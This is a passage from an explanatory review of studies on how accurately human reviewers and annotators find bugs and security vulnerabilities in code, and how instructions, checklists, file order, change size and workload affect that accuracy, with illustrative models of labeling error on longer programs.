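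None of the developers reported low confidence in their security judgements. They spent about nine minutes on each, compared with 6.8 for correctness. Their notes suggest that security took longer partly because they could test whether code worked, but needed specialist knowledge to tell whether it was secure.

### Looking for flaws in a whole application

Asking reviewers to list the flaws they find avoids the problem of ties. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of this kind, in which 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command; cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's script in another visitor's browser; and cross-site request forgery, which makes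 a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended.

No developer found all seven vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more partly because they reported suspicions more readily. Braz and Bacchelli report that the researchers considered manual review potentially expensive and impractical because finding a vulnerability can take several reviewers.

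### A famous flaw and an obscure one

How many reviewers it takes depends heavily on the flaw. Braz and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. They didn't mention security. At random, 80 people received a version with one flaw and 66 a version with another. Shortened and put into Python, the two flawed functions look like this:

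```python
def find_employee(employee_id):
    return run("SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id='" + employee_id + "'")

def cost_of_extra_days(days, level):
    return days * price_factor(level) * 10
```

The first function is open to SQL injection. An attacker who enters `' or '1'='1` as the employee number closes the quoted string early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every employee. The second function, which charges for days of holiday, accepts a negative number of days. Someone who enters minus five gets a negative bill, so the company owes them money.

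Both flaws arise because the program doesn't check its input, and the code change contained everything reviewers needed to find them. SQL injection is a textbook attack with a recognisable pattern, but to find the negative-number flaw, reviewers had to think up the attack themselves. Of the 80 people who could have found the SQL injection, 52 did (65 per cent), compared with 14 of the 66 who could have found the negative-number flaw (21 per cent).

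Reviewers were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection. Braz and colleagues describe it as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of people who found the flaw divided by the number who missed it.

Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, a mishandled edge case, which 76 of the 146 people (52 per cent) found. This rate falls between those for the two vulnerabilities, so these reviewers weren't uniformly worse at finding security flaws than ordinary bugs. People who found the bug were no more or less likely to find the vulnerability, which suggests that the bug didn't distract reviewers from the vulnerability and that those who missed the vulnerability didn't do so through lack of effort.

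At these rates, a team would need three randomly chosen reviewers to get the chance that everyone misses the SQL injection below 10 per cent, and ten to do the same for the negative number. Using an average rate for both flaws would hide this difference. A team that chose its number of reviewers by testing them on SQL injection would miss the negative number about half the time.

### Separating attention from knowledge

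A reviewer can miss a vulnerability because they weren't looking for one or because they didn't recognise it. To tell these causes apart, Braz and colleagues told participants after the first review that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Anyone who hadn't found it could look again.

On this second attempt, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, and 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number found that. Counting both attempts, 81 per cent found the SQL injection and 32 per cent found the negative number. So roughly half of the misses on the SQL injection look like lapses of attention, compared with about one in seven on the negative number.

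The warning came with a second reading of the code, and no comparison group reread it without a warning, so the extra time could explain some of the new finds. But nobody found the ordinary bug on the second reading, although nearly half of all participants had missed it on the first. The warning probably redirected people's attention, and they may have stopped looking for anything except vulnerabilities.

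After revealing the flaws, the researchers asked why people had missed them. Among those who never found the SQL injection, the most common reason was lack of knowledge or experience, with seven mentions. For the negative number, participants mentioned inattention ten times, a focus on other aspects of the code nine times and lack of knowledge six times. Eight mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Participants gave these explanations after seeing the answer, when inattention is easier to admit than ignorance. But programmers know that a number can be negative, so they may have lacked the habit of asking how somebody could exploit that.

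A second experiment tested attention more directly. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 people to four groups, all of whom reviewed the same 160-line change to a website's registration system. One group received no special instructions. Another was told to look for security issues and given a definition of a vulnerability. A third received the same instructions and a 22-item security checklist, which the researchers had condensed from a 78-item industry list. The last group's checklist contained only the seven items relevant to this change.

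The code had two vulnerabilities. When the program failed to save a new account, it copied the database command, including the user's private details, into a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated hash function. A hash function scrambles a password into a value that is supposed to be hard to reverse, but MD5 is so fast that attackers can try huge numbers of guesses.

| Group | Found the leak into the log | Found the weak hash |
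|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Told to look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Same, with 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Same, with 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Going by the published counts, 8 of the 33 people without instructions found at least one vulnerability (24 per cent), compared with 84 of the 117 in the other groups (72 per cent). Braz and colleagues call this an eightfold increase, but that is again a ratio of odds, and the probability tripled. Because people were assigned to groups at random and each reviewed the code only once, this is stronger evidence that attention has an effect than the second readings in the first experiment.

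Instructions couldn't supply missing knowledge. Among the people told to look for security issues but given no checklist, 16 missed the weak hash, and seven of those 16 blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. A checklist item about hashing doesn't help someone who thinks MD5 is a good choice, as one participant with a checklist did. Spotting the leak into the log takes less specialist knowledge, but a reviewer has to look at the error-handling code and notice what it writes. People in the no-checklist group who missed the leak most often said they had overlooked it.

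The checklists didn't significantly improve on the instructions alone, but the experiment was too small to show that they are useless. For the weak hash, reviewers given the seven-item checklist did seven percentage points better than those given only the instructions, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the checklist could have moderately helped or harmed. Some reviewers also admitted ignoring the checklist or reading it only after their review, so the experiment measured the effect of being given a checklist, which may differ from the effect of using one.

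### Judging proposed security fixes

Reviewers also have to decide whether a proposed fix removes a vulnerability. This judgement isn't easy, even though they know what the flaw is and where to look. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, gave 72 master's students in computer science seven vulnerabilities from real Java projects. For each one, the students saw four or five patches from automatic repair tools, all of which had passed the project's tests. They labelled every patch correct, partially correct or wrong, and chose one to adopt. A partially correct patch removed the vulnerability but could break something else.

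Of the 511 patches that the students adopted, 281 (55 per cent) were wrong. This figure overstates how readily they accepted bad fixes, because they had to choose a patch each time, and three of the seven vulnerabilities had no correct patch. For the other four, they adopted a correct patch 51 per cent of the time and a wrong one 31 per cent. Choosing at random would have produced a correct patch about 36 per cent of the time.

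In Papotti and colleagues' full table of answers, the students called 67 per cent of the wrong patches wrong, but they also called 56 per cent of the correct patches wrong. The researchers conclude that wrong patches are easier to recognise than correct ones, but these figures suggest that the students tended to reject patches in general and were only slightly better than chance at telling which ones were wrong. Having to pick one favourite from each set may have encouraged them to reject correct patches, since some sets contained several.

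The students had about an hour and a half of training in finding vulnerabilities, and 58 per cent had no earlier experience of it. One noticed that two patches deleted the unsafe code while two others encoded it, but wasn't sure whether encoding would reduce the risk. Professional security reviewers might do better, but the tests couldn't help them either, because every patch had already passed them.

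In the second half of the experiment, the researchers told the students that one of the tools specialised in security and let them change their choices. This was true for one group, but the tool described to the other group was an ordinary repair tool. Students in both groups moved towards patches with the security label, whether or not those patches were correct. In the group given true information, students switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times. The real security tool had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities.

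Papotti and colleagues attribute the switching to authority bias, a tendency to defer to a supposed expert. They had no control group that reconsidered its choices without new information, but second thoughts alone wouldn't explain why students moved towards the labelled tool. This is another reason to hide the source of the code from annotators. Researchers should also randomise the order of the options, since the students seemed to favour patches near the top of the list.

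### Deciding what to tell annotators

Annotators hired to judge security should be told that this is their task. Without instructions, one person in 33 found the leak into the log. If that were the true rate, it would take 75 randomly chosen reviewers to bring the chance that they all miss the leak below 10 per cent. With instructions, four would be enough. One in 33 is a very rough estimate, but adding a sentence of instructions is clearly cheaper than hiring dozens of extra reviewers.

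Telling annotators that a vulnerability is definitely present rules out the possibility that the code is safe, so their answers can't provide a false-alarm rate for whole programs. It also encourages them to settle for any fault they find, as did the eight people who mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. If those eight had only labeled the program "vulnerable", a scorer would have marked them all correct. Studies should ask annotators to locate the flaw and describe a way to exploit it, and should include safe programs in the set.

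Naming the type of flaw narrows the question further. An annotator asked "can an attacker inject a database command here?" knows what to look for and can answer more definitely, but a "no" doesn't rule out problems with negative numbers or weak hashes. This suits a dataset about one kind of vulnerability but is too narrow for a general "secure" label. Braz and colleagues didn't test naming a single flaw in advance in either experiment. Their seven-item checklist came closest, since it included items related to both vulnerabilities, but it produced no clear improvement.

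### What extra vigilance costs

These experiments don't show how many false alarms the instructions or checklists caused. Every participant in the 2022 experiment reviewed the same vulnerable code, and the published results count only finds and misses. Braz and colleagues mention a study in which undergraduates raised half as many false alarms and found more faults when they read with a checklist than when they read without one. Other studies they cite found no significant difference in the number of faults detected. None of these studies shows how a security checklist would perform when most of the code is sound.

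The web-application experiment gives some reason for concern, because real and false reports rose together. To take invented figures, suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable, and unprompted annotators flag 20 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the sound ones. They find 20 vulnerabilities and raise 45 false alarms. If instructions triple both rates, they find 60 vulnerabilities and raise 135 false alarms. The share of correct flags stays at 31 per cent, but somebody has to investigate 195 flags instead of 65. The extra work may be worthwhile to catch 40 more vulnerabilities. A project can measure its own rates by mixing sound programs into a trial run.

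A long checklist also uses up reading time. Of the 76 people who had one, 32 said it helped, and 10 said they could have found the vulnerabilities without it. The seven-item list did about as well as the 22-item one, so there is little reason to start with the longer version.

### Selecting annotators

Years of experience are a poor basis for choosing security annotators. In both experiments by Braz and colleagues, years of professional programming did not significantly predict whether someone found a vulnerability, after controlling for other factors. Kaufman and colleagues found the same for judging assertions. In the first Braz experiment, people who reviewed code more often, or who said they actively considered vulnerabilities while programming, were more likely to find one. In the second, only considering vulnerabilities predicted detection, and only for the leak into the log. Braz and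 colleagues tested around twenty characteristics in each experiment, so one or two could appear significant by chance.

Specific knowledge seems more useful. People who found the SQL injection were more likely to have taken security courses, be familiar with vulnerabilities and keep their knowledge up to date. This fits participants' comments on the weak hash, which people tended to find if they already knew MD5 was broken.

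A short trial on code with deliberately planted flaws is therefore a better test of a reviewer than a CV. It should cover each kind of flaw that matters to the project, because someone who is good at finding SQL injection may not be good at finding mishandled negative numbers. It should also include code without flaws, or the project will hire the people who flag the most. A trial with only ten flaws gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points for someone who finds half of them, so it can exclude very weak candidates but can't rank the rest. For a team, it makes sense to choose people who find different flaws, even if another candidate has a slightly higher score.

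### Why these annotators don't represent ordinary review

The accuracy of annotators who are looking for vulnerabilities is a poor guide to how many an ordinary code review would catch. When Braz and Bacchelli asked 182 practitioners which issues they focus on during review, only nine mentioned security. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it. Some may have thought security too obvious to mention, but the 2022 experiment suggests that many reviewers don't look for vulnerabilities until someone asks them to.

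To learn what its ordinary reviews miss, a company has to test reviewers without warning them. It could add a vulnerability to a realistic change, ask for a normal review, and explain the purpose afterwards. The uninstructed group in the 2022 experiment is the closest match to these conditions, and three-quarters of its members found neither vulnerability. But they still knew they were in a study of code review, and they had no colleague waiting for the change and no stake in the product.

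## What happens when the code under review gets longer

Most of the experiments described so far used 160 lines of code or fewer. Real reviews often involve much more, because the program is longer, the change under review is larger, or the reviewer has more changes to get through in a week. An annotator who labels whole programs has more to read as the programs grow, but a reviewer may see only ten changed lines of a million-line program. Nearly all the evidence comes from reviewers, so it mostly concerns the size of the change.

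### Swapped arguments in 31 lines and in 490

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, asked programmers to review three changes to jEdit, a text editor written in Java. Reviewers saw 31 lines from two files for the smallest change, and 233 and 490 lines from seven files each for the other two. The changes already contained a few bugs, and the researchers added more, bringing the totals to three in the small change and ten and nine in the larger ones. Participants saw the old and new code side by side in a web browser, looked only for code that would behave wrongly, and took as long as they liked. Of the 92 people who submitted the first review, 50 finished all three, and 46 of those were professional developers.

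On average, they found 59 per cent of the bugs in the small change and 35 per cent of those in the larger ones. Some of this gap could arise because the bugs were different, so Baum and colleagues also compared a single kind of mistake that appeared in both the 31-line and the 490-line change. Shortened and put into Python, the small change's version looks like this:

```python
def column_moved(from_index, to_index):
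    ...

def on_drag(event):
    table.column_moved(event.to_index, event.from_index)
```

The last line passes the two positions in the wrong order, so when a user drags column 2 to place 5, the program moves column 5 to place 2. Each function looks fine by itself, so a reader has to compare the call with the definition to notice the swap.

In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76 per cent) found the swap. The 490-line change contained two such swaps; 19 participants (38 per cent) found the first and 16 (32 per cent) found the second. Everyone reviewed both changes, so differences in skill between people can't explain the drop. Twenty people found the swap in the small change but missed the first one in the large change, while only one person did the reverse.

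Tiredness probably explains little of the drop. Although the small review always came first, the two larger ones came in random order, and participants found the swaps about equally often in either position. A more serious problem is that the larger changes were also more complex, and Baum and colleagues did not try to separate size from complexity. The number of lines seems to be a poor guide to how many bugs people find here. Participants found 35 per cent of the bugs in each of the larger changes, although one was twice as long as the other. Much of the longer one was code that had only been moved, while the shorter one had more complicated logic.

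Participants also read the larger changes much faster. They spent an average of 8.5 minutes on the 31-line change, or about 16 seconds per line, compared with about seven seconds per line on the 233-line change and three on the 490-line change. Participants set their own pace, and in the researchers' regression model, 15 extra minutes of reviewing was associated with roughly one more bug found across the three changes. This fits the idea that longer code is harder to judge because reviewers spend less time on each line, but conscientious people may both take longer and read better. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the larger changes overloaded participants or whether participants chose to put in less effort than the task needed.

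### Memory and faults in several places

To test whether memory matters, the researchers had 45 of the participants memorise short series of letters, doing arithmetic between letters. Tests like this measure working memory, which holds information for a short time while a person uses it. The scores were almost unrelated to how many bugs people found overall. The correlation was −0.01 for bugs that a reader can see in one place, and a modest but statistically significant 0.24 for bugs that require combining several parts of the code, such as the swapped arguments.

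People with low memory scores found few of these scattered bugs, while some people with high scores found few and others found many. A good memory therefore seems to help people find scattered bugs, but it isn't enough on its own. This result is based on only six scattered bugs across the three changes.

If overloaded memory caused the drop in accuracy on larger changes, people with low memory scores should have had the largest drop. Baum and colleagues found nothing close to a statistically significant effect of this kind, but 45 people may have been too few to reveal one.

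The published averages suggest that as changes grow, reviewers' detection rate falls more for scattered bugs than for single-place ones. Participants found 50 per cent of the single-place bugs in the small change and 38 per cent of those in the larger ones. For scattered bugs, the figures were 76 and 27 per cent. This comparison is rough because the small change had only one scattered bug. A plausible reason for the difference is that the function and the call that misused it fitted on the same screen in the small change, while in a larger change a reader may have scrolled past one half of a bug long before reaching the other.

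The researchers also varied the order of the parts in the larger changes. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 bugs per hour when related parts appeared together and 7.0 when they were scattered. The rates varied so much between people that this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Bugs in the last file

Code review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether files at the bottom get a worse review. They wrote a code change spanning five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and put one bug in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the 106 participants, they swapped these two files. Participants did not know that the study was about file order or that the researchers had planted bugs.

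One bug was in a function that calculates discounts. According to its documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10 per cent off, but the code checks for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 get no discount. The other bug was a missing `break`, the Java statement that stops a program from running on into the next case. Without it, the program doubled the cost of shipping to the United Kingdom.

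| Bug | Found in the first file | Found in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the discount bug had 64 per cent lower odds of being found in the last file. Its probability of being found fell from 61 to 36 per cent, a relative drop of about 41 per cent. Later work has sometimes wrongly described the 64 per cent as a difference in probability and applied it to both bugs.

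The difference for the missing `break` was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that position affects this bug less because a reader can recognise it as a pattern, whereas finding the discount bug requires comparing the code with its documentation. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The drop was 25 percentage points for the discount bug and 9 for the missing `break`, each with a margin of error of almost 20 points, so the true effects could be the same.

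Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. After seeing the answers, 73 per cent said the file's position had not influenced whether they found the discount bug. Reviewers seem more worried when the question is general. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports a survey of 1,355 developers in which 64 per cent expressed concern or uncertainty about whether the default file order makes them miss bugs, and 58 per cent said it made them switch context more. Neither set of opinions measures accuracy, and the experiment gives some reason to distrust people's judgement of their own reviews.

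Everyone in the experiment reviewed the same amount of code, so the result shows an effect of file position, not length. It does suggest that length could do harm if attention keeps falling from file to file, because a fifty-file change would then have many more files that get little attention. But attention might level off after the first few files, or reviewers might take a break and recover. Fregnan and colleagues expected a stronger effect in larger changes, but they didn't test them because they thought too many participants would give up.

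The researchers also analysed pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Files that appeared later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines and for test files, which attract fewer comments and tend to come late in the alphabet. This makes it more likely that the pattern occurs outside the laboratory, but reviewers may have read a file carefully and left no comments because they found no problems.

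### The 200-to-400-line rule

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises one source of this advice, a ten-month study at the technology company Cisco that ended in May 2006. Fifty developers working on a teleconferencing product reviewed every change before it became part of the program. Smart Bear, which sold the review software, analysed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. That is an average of 1,280 lines per review, although a few very large changes may account for much of the total.

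For each review, the analysts divided the number of bugs found by the number of lines. This figure, called defect density, fell sharply once a change exceeded 200 lines. They treated defect density as a measure of how effective the reviewer was, and concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the maximum.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the number of bugs found per line depends on two things:

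bugs found per line = share of bugs found × bugs present per line

Defect density, measured as bugs found per thousand lines, can be lower for a longer change even when reviewers find the same share of the bugs. Suppose a 100-line change contains four bugs and its reviewer finds three, while an 800-line change contains eight and its reviewer finds six. Both reviewers found 75 per cent of the bugs, but defect density is 30 for the shorter change and 7.5 for the longer one.

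Larger changes could well have fewer bugs per line. They often include code that somebody moved, renamed or generated automatically, which adds many lines and few new mistakes. The experiment by Baum and colleagues shows how misleading the measure can be, because they knew how many bugs each change contained:

| Change | Bugs present per thousand lines | Bugs found per thousand lines | Share of bugs found |
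|---|---|---|---|
| 31 lines | 97 | 57 | 59% |
| 233 lines | 43 | 15 | 35% |
| 490 lines | 18 | 6 | 35% |

From the smallest change to the largest, the number of bugs reviewers found per line fell by a factor of nine, while the share of bugs they found fell by a factor of less than two. Between the two larger changes, the number found per line more than halved, although the share found stayed the same. The per-line figures depend on how many bugs the researchers chose to plant, so they don't describe typical changes. But anyone who judged the reviewers by these figures alone would have greatly overestimated the effect of size.

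Another Cisco finding is ambiguous in the same way. Some authors had added explanatory notes to their changes before the review, and reviewers found hardly any bugs in those changes. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made reviewers less critical. After reading 300 of these reviews, the analysts concluded that the first explanation was right. They therefore took a low defect density as a sign of good code when authors had prepared the change, but as a sign of poor reviewing when the change was large, and they report no similar check of the large changes.

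The recommended speed of at most 400 to 500 lines an hour has the same weakness, since people may review code faster when it has fewer bugs. The 60-minute limit comes mainly from the other two limits, because reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour. This calculation adds no new evidence, though AgileConnection says that other studies support the limit.

The Cisco records show that reviewers reported fewer bugs per line in larger changes, which a manager could use to estimate how many reports to expect. The records can't show what share of the bugs reviewers missed, because nobody counted the bugs that remained. They fit a steep drop in accuracy above 200 lines, a slight drop or no drop. The experiment with jEdit makes some drop likely, but it included nothing between 31 and 233 lines, so it can't support a threshold of 200.

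Counting the bugs found has the opposite problem. Baum and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects in which reviewers found more bugs in larger changes. They suggest that larger changes contained more bugs and that reviewers found a smaller share of them, but neither claim could be confirmed from the records.

### Useful comments at Microsoft

Microsoft's records suggest a much higher threshold than Cisco's, though the two aren't directly comparable because Cisco's is in lines, Microsoft's is in files, and the studies measure different outcomes. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford report in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that reviews covering more files had a lower rate of useful feedback, but that the decline became noticeable only at 20 or more changed files.

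At Microsoft, the developer who wrote the change judged whether each comment was useful. Only about 15 per cent of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible bug, and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. A reviewer could therefore leave many useful comments while missing every bug. The share of comments that are useful can also fall even when reviewers find as many bugs as before. If a reviewer makes five comments on a small change and four are useful, then makes ten on a large change and six are useful, the share drops from 80 to 60 per cent even though the number of useful comments has risen.

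On average, code authors considered 33 per cent of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the program, and about 67 per cent by the third review. If large changes more often take reviewers into unfamiliar code, unfamiliarity could explain some of the apparent effect of size. Czerwonka and colleagues do not separate the effects of size and familiarity in their summary, and they do not count the bugs that reviewers missed.

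### Vulnerabilities caught and missed in Chromium OS

Counting the bugs that reviewers miss in real projects requires a record of those bugs. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) assembled one for Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, whose developers must have every change reviewed. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, they compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a vulnerability with 374 in which reviewers approved code containing one.

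The researchers searched the comments on about 405,000 code reviews for 105 security-related words, such as "overflow" and "exploit", to find vulnerabilities that reviewers had caught. Two researchers then read the promising matches. They counted a catch if the reviewer had pointed out a possible vulnerability, both researchers agreed that the code was vulnerable, and the code's author had acknowledged the problem or changed the code.

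To find vulnerabilities that reviewers had missed, the researchers started from 239 that developers later fixed. For each line that a fix changed, the version history shows which earlier change last modified it. They followed these links back to the changes that had introduced the vulnerabilities, checked those changes by hand and looked up the reviews that had approved them. The study therefore includes only missed vulnerabilities that somebody eventually discovered.

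Reviews that covered more directories (folders of code) were less likely to be catches, and the number of directories predicted the outcome better than any other factor in the model. The researchers report an odds ratio of 0.76, which they interpret as the change in the odds for each additional directory. The number of directories closely tracked the number of files and the number of changed lines, so they kept only directories in the model. Reviewers could have struggled with the amount of code, the number of files or how widely the change was spread, and the model can't distinguish these explanations.

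The way the researchers collected misses may also have exaggerated the effect. When a fix led back to several earlier changes, they prioritized the changes responsible for the most lines, which tend to be larger. They did not select catches this way. The manual checks may have corrected some of this bias, but misses could still look larger than catches even if size had no effect on reviewers.

The two groups also contained different kinds of vulnerability:

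| Kind of vulnerability | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 |
| Using a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Failing to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Failing to control access properly | 8 | 58 |

The second and third rows differ in how much code a reviewer may have to read. A reviewer can often see within one function that the code reserves memory and never gives it back, but may have to follow the memory through several functions to see that the program uses it after giving it back. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch vulnerabilities that are visible in a few lines and miss those that require more context or a test run. The results for the scattered bugs in jEdit agree with this.

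These counts aren't detection rates, however. A comment about a dangerous function counted as a catch even if no attacker could have exploited the function. Without a comment, the same harmless line might never have entered the list of vulnerabilities that needed fixing, so it wouldn't have counted as a miss. The true detection rate for dangerous functions is therefore probably below 100 per cent. Likewise, the 516 catches and 374 misses don't mean that reviewers caught 58 per cent of vulnerabilities, because the researchers gathered the two groups separately.

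Reviewers with more reviewing experience were, oddly, more likely to miss a vulnerability, which is another reason not to read these associations as causes. Experience might make people careless, but projects may also give their hardest changes to their most experienced reviewers. Similarly, reviewers could miss more vulnerabilities in large changes because developers tend to make those changes in the parts of the program where vulnerabilities are hardest to see.

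### A bug fix in the next change

In the largest of these studies, *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) found that very small changes can carry as much risk as very large ones. They analysed about 330,000 pull requests, each changing at least two files, from 182 open-source projects. They wanted to know whether reviewers miss more bugs in files that appear late in the list or belong to large pull requests.

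There were too many reviews to check for bugs by hand, so the researchers looked at the next pull request that changed each file. Suppose a file appears in pull request 10 and developers next change it in pull request 33. If a commit in number 33 changes the file and has a message containing a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash", the study counts the file as having had a bug that the reviewers of number 10 missed.

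By this measure, 57 per cent of the files contained a missed bug, which is hard to believe as an estimate of how often reviewers fail. The fix might repair a fault that had been in the file for years and had nothing to do with pull request 10. The measure also misses bugs that developers fixed only after changing the file for some other reason. The percentage excludes files that nobody changed again, which are probably among the least buggy. The researchers checked a sample of 384 commit messages and found that their keywords identified bug fixes well, but that check can't show when a bug entered the code or whether a reviewer could have seen it.

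The rate was 56.7 per cent for files in first position and 61.5 per cent for those in thirtieth. This difference is much smaller than in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, and it may not be due to position at all. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison is partly between large pull requests and pull requests of all sizes.

The share of files with a follow-up fix was roughly U-shaped as pull requests grew. It was more than 60 per cent when the pull request changed two or three files, 35 per cent at ten files and over 59 per cent above twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overload them. The suggestion about context is reasonable, because a single function is often not enough to identify a vulnerability.

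Another possible explanation is that developers struggling with a difficult bug may submit several small fixes in a row, each making the previous one look like a failed review. The drop at ten files is suspiciously deep and could come from a few projects that routinely make changes of that size. The researchers compared raw rates without adjusting for project or kind of change, although they found similar results when they looked only at files containing program code. Their results are a reason to doubt that smaller changes are always safer, but they don't show that developers should aim for ten files.

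The study gives clearer evidence about comments. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by 8.7 per cent. If that rate holds, ten more files lower the odds by about 60 per cent. Files that later needed a bug fix had received slightly more comments than others, probably because reviewers pay more attention to risky code. The number of comments is therefore a poor measure of whether reviewers found the bugs.

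### When each reviewer has more to review

A reviewer's workload can also grow because colleagues submit more changes, which AI coding tools have made common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026 at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal for engineers to use AI to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests each completed.

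The company reached roughly double its earlier output in April 2026. By then, it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. The additional pull requests were also larger, so developers had not met the target just by splitting the same work into smaller ones.

The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were. When people did review, they increasingly approved the change without commenting. They may have been reading less carefully, but it is also possible that the automated reviewer had already flagged the obvious problems or that the code needed fewer corrections.

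Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and the rate of later fixes also stayed flat. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that reviewers were still catching the same share of bugs. A team undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, and the records end in the month when output peaked, so bugs from the busiest period had little time to surface. Who wrote the code, which tools checked it and how much work reviewers had all changed together, and an improvement in one could have hidden a decline in another.

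He and colleagues measured reviewers' workload, how they responded and how long changes took to get through review. These measures capture effort and delay, not how accurately reviewers label code. To learn whether a doubled workload makes reviewers less accurate, someone would have to give them changes with known bugs before and after the increase.

### Separating program length from the rest

None of these studies isolates the effect of program length. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, all three changes came from jEdit, so the total program length was the same in every condition, and participants could not open the rest of the program. The field studies cover programs of many lengths, but they compare changes or workloads, not similar bugs in short and long programs.

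Labeling an entire program is somewhat like reviewing one huge change, so the evidence on change size is relevant. But a change comes with a description and an older version to compare it with, both of which help a reviewer decide where to look. A program of 50,000 lines is also about a hundred times longer than the largest change in the controlled experiments, which had 490 lines. A trend based on changes of 31 to 490 lines can't be trusted to continue that far.

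| What varied | Study | What counted as a missed bug | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | None of these studies | – | – |
| Change size, along with complexity | Baum and colleagues | A known bug that the participant did not report | 59% of bugs found in 31 lines; 35% in 233 and in 490 lines |
| Change size | AgileConnection, on Cisco | Nothing; the study counted only bugs found | Fewer bugs found per line above 200 lines |
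| Change size | Czerwonka and colleagues | Nothing; authors judged whether comments were useful | Lower rate of useful feedback, noticeable from 20 files |
| Change size, measured in directories | Paul and colleagues | A vulnerability that developers later fixed and the researchers traced back to the change | Lower odds of a catch with more directories |
| Change size and file position | Rahman and colleagues | A bug fix the next time developers changed the file | Over 60% of files at 2–3 files per change, 35% at ten, over 59% above twenty |
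| File position, with change size fixed | Fregnan and colleagues | A planted bug that the participant did not report | One bug found by 61% in the first file and 36% in the last; no clear effect for the other |
| Total volume | He and colleagues | Nothing; the study tracked undone changes and later fixes | Twice the load per reviewer and more approvals without comment; rates of undone changes and later fixes flat |

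## Predicting accuracy on long programs and testing the prediction

Without a study that isolates program length, anyone who needs an error rate for 1,000-line programs has to extrapolate from short ones. Two simple models can be used for this, one based on errors adding up over many parts and the other on limited time. The inputs used here are invented, so the results are illustrations, not estimates. But the models predict different effects of length on labels, which makes them useful for planning an experiment.

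### Errors over many parts

Suppose a program has n parts, such as functions, and an annotator judges them one by one. The annotator flags 80 per cent of the parts that contain a bug and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the sound ones. One flag is enough for the whole program to get the label "buggy". If the errors are independent, then

chance of passing a sound program = 0.98^n

chance of flagging a program with one bug = 1 − 0.2 × 0.98^(n − 1)

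The second formula holds because a program with one bug gets the label "safe" only if the annotator misses the bug and raises no false alarm on the other n − 1 parts.

| Parts | Sound programs passed | Programs with one bug flagged | Bug itself found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 82% | 83% | 80% |
| 50 | 36% | 93% | 80% |

Annotators find the same 80 per cent of bugs as programs grow, but they correctly label more of the buggy programs because they raise more false alarms. Scoring only the labels would therefore make them seem better at catching bugs in longer programs. At 50 parts, about one in seven of the correct "buggy" labels belongs to a program where the annotator missed the bug and raised a false alarm elsewhere.

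Annotators must therefore locate the fault, as in security reviews, and scorers should count a bug as found only if the report matches it. Annotators should also keep reading after the first suspected fault. If they stop at the first flag, and the bug is equally likely to be in any of the 50 parts, they label the program correctly 93 per cent of the time but flag the real bug only 51 per cent of the time.

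The model assumes that every part is equally hard, that each can be judged alone, and that there is time to read them all. The independence assumption matters most for sound programs. An annotator who misunderstands one convention may flag every function that uses it, so false alarms are concentrated in a few programs. If false alarms always occurred together, 98 per cent of sound programs would pass at any length, compared with the 36 per cent in the table, which assumes that they occur independently.

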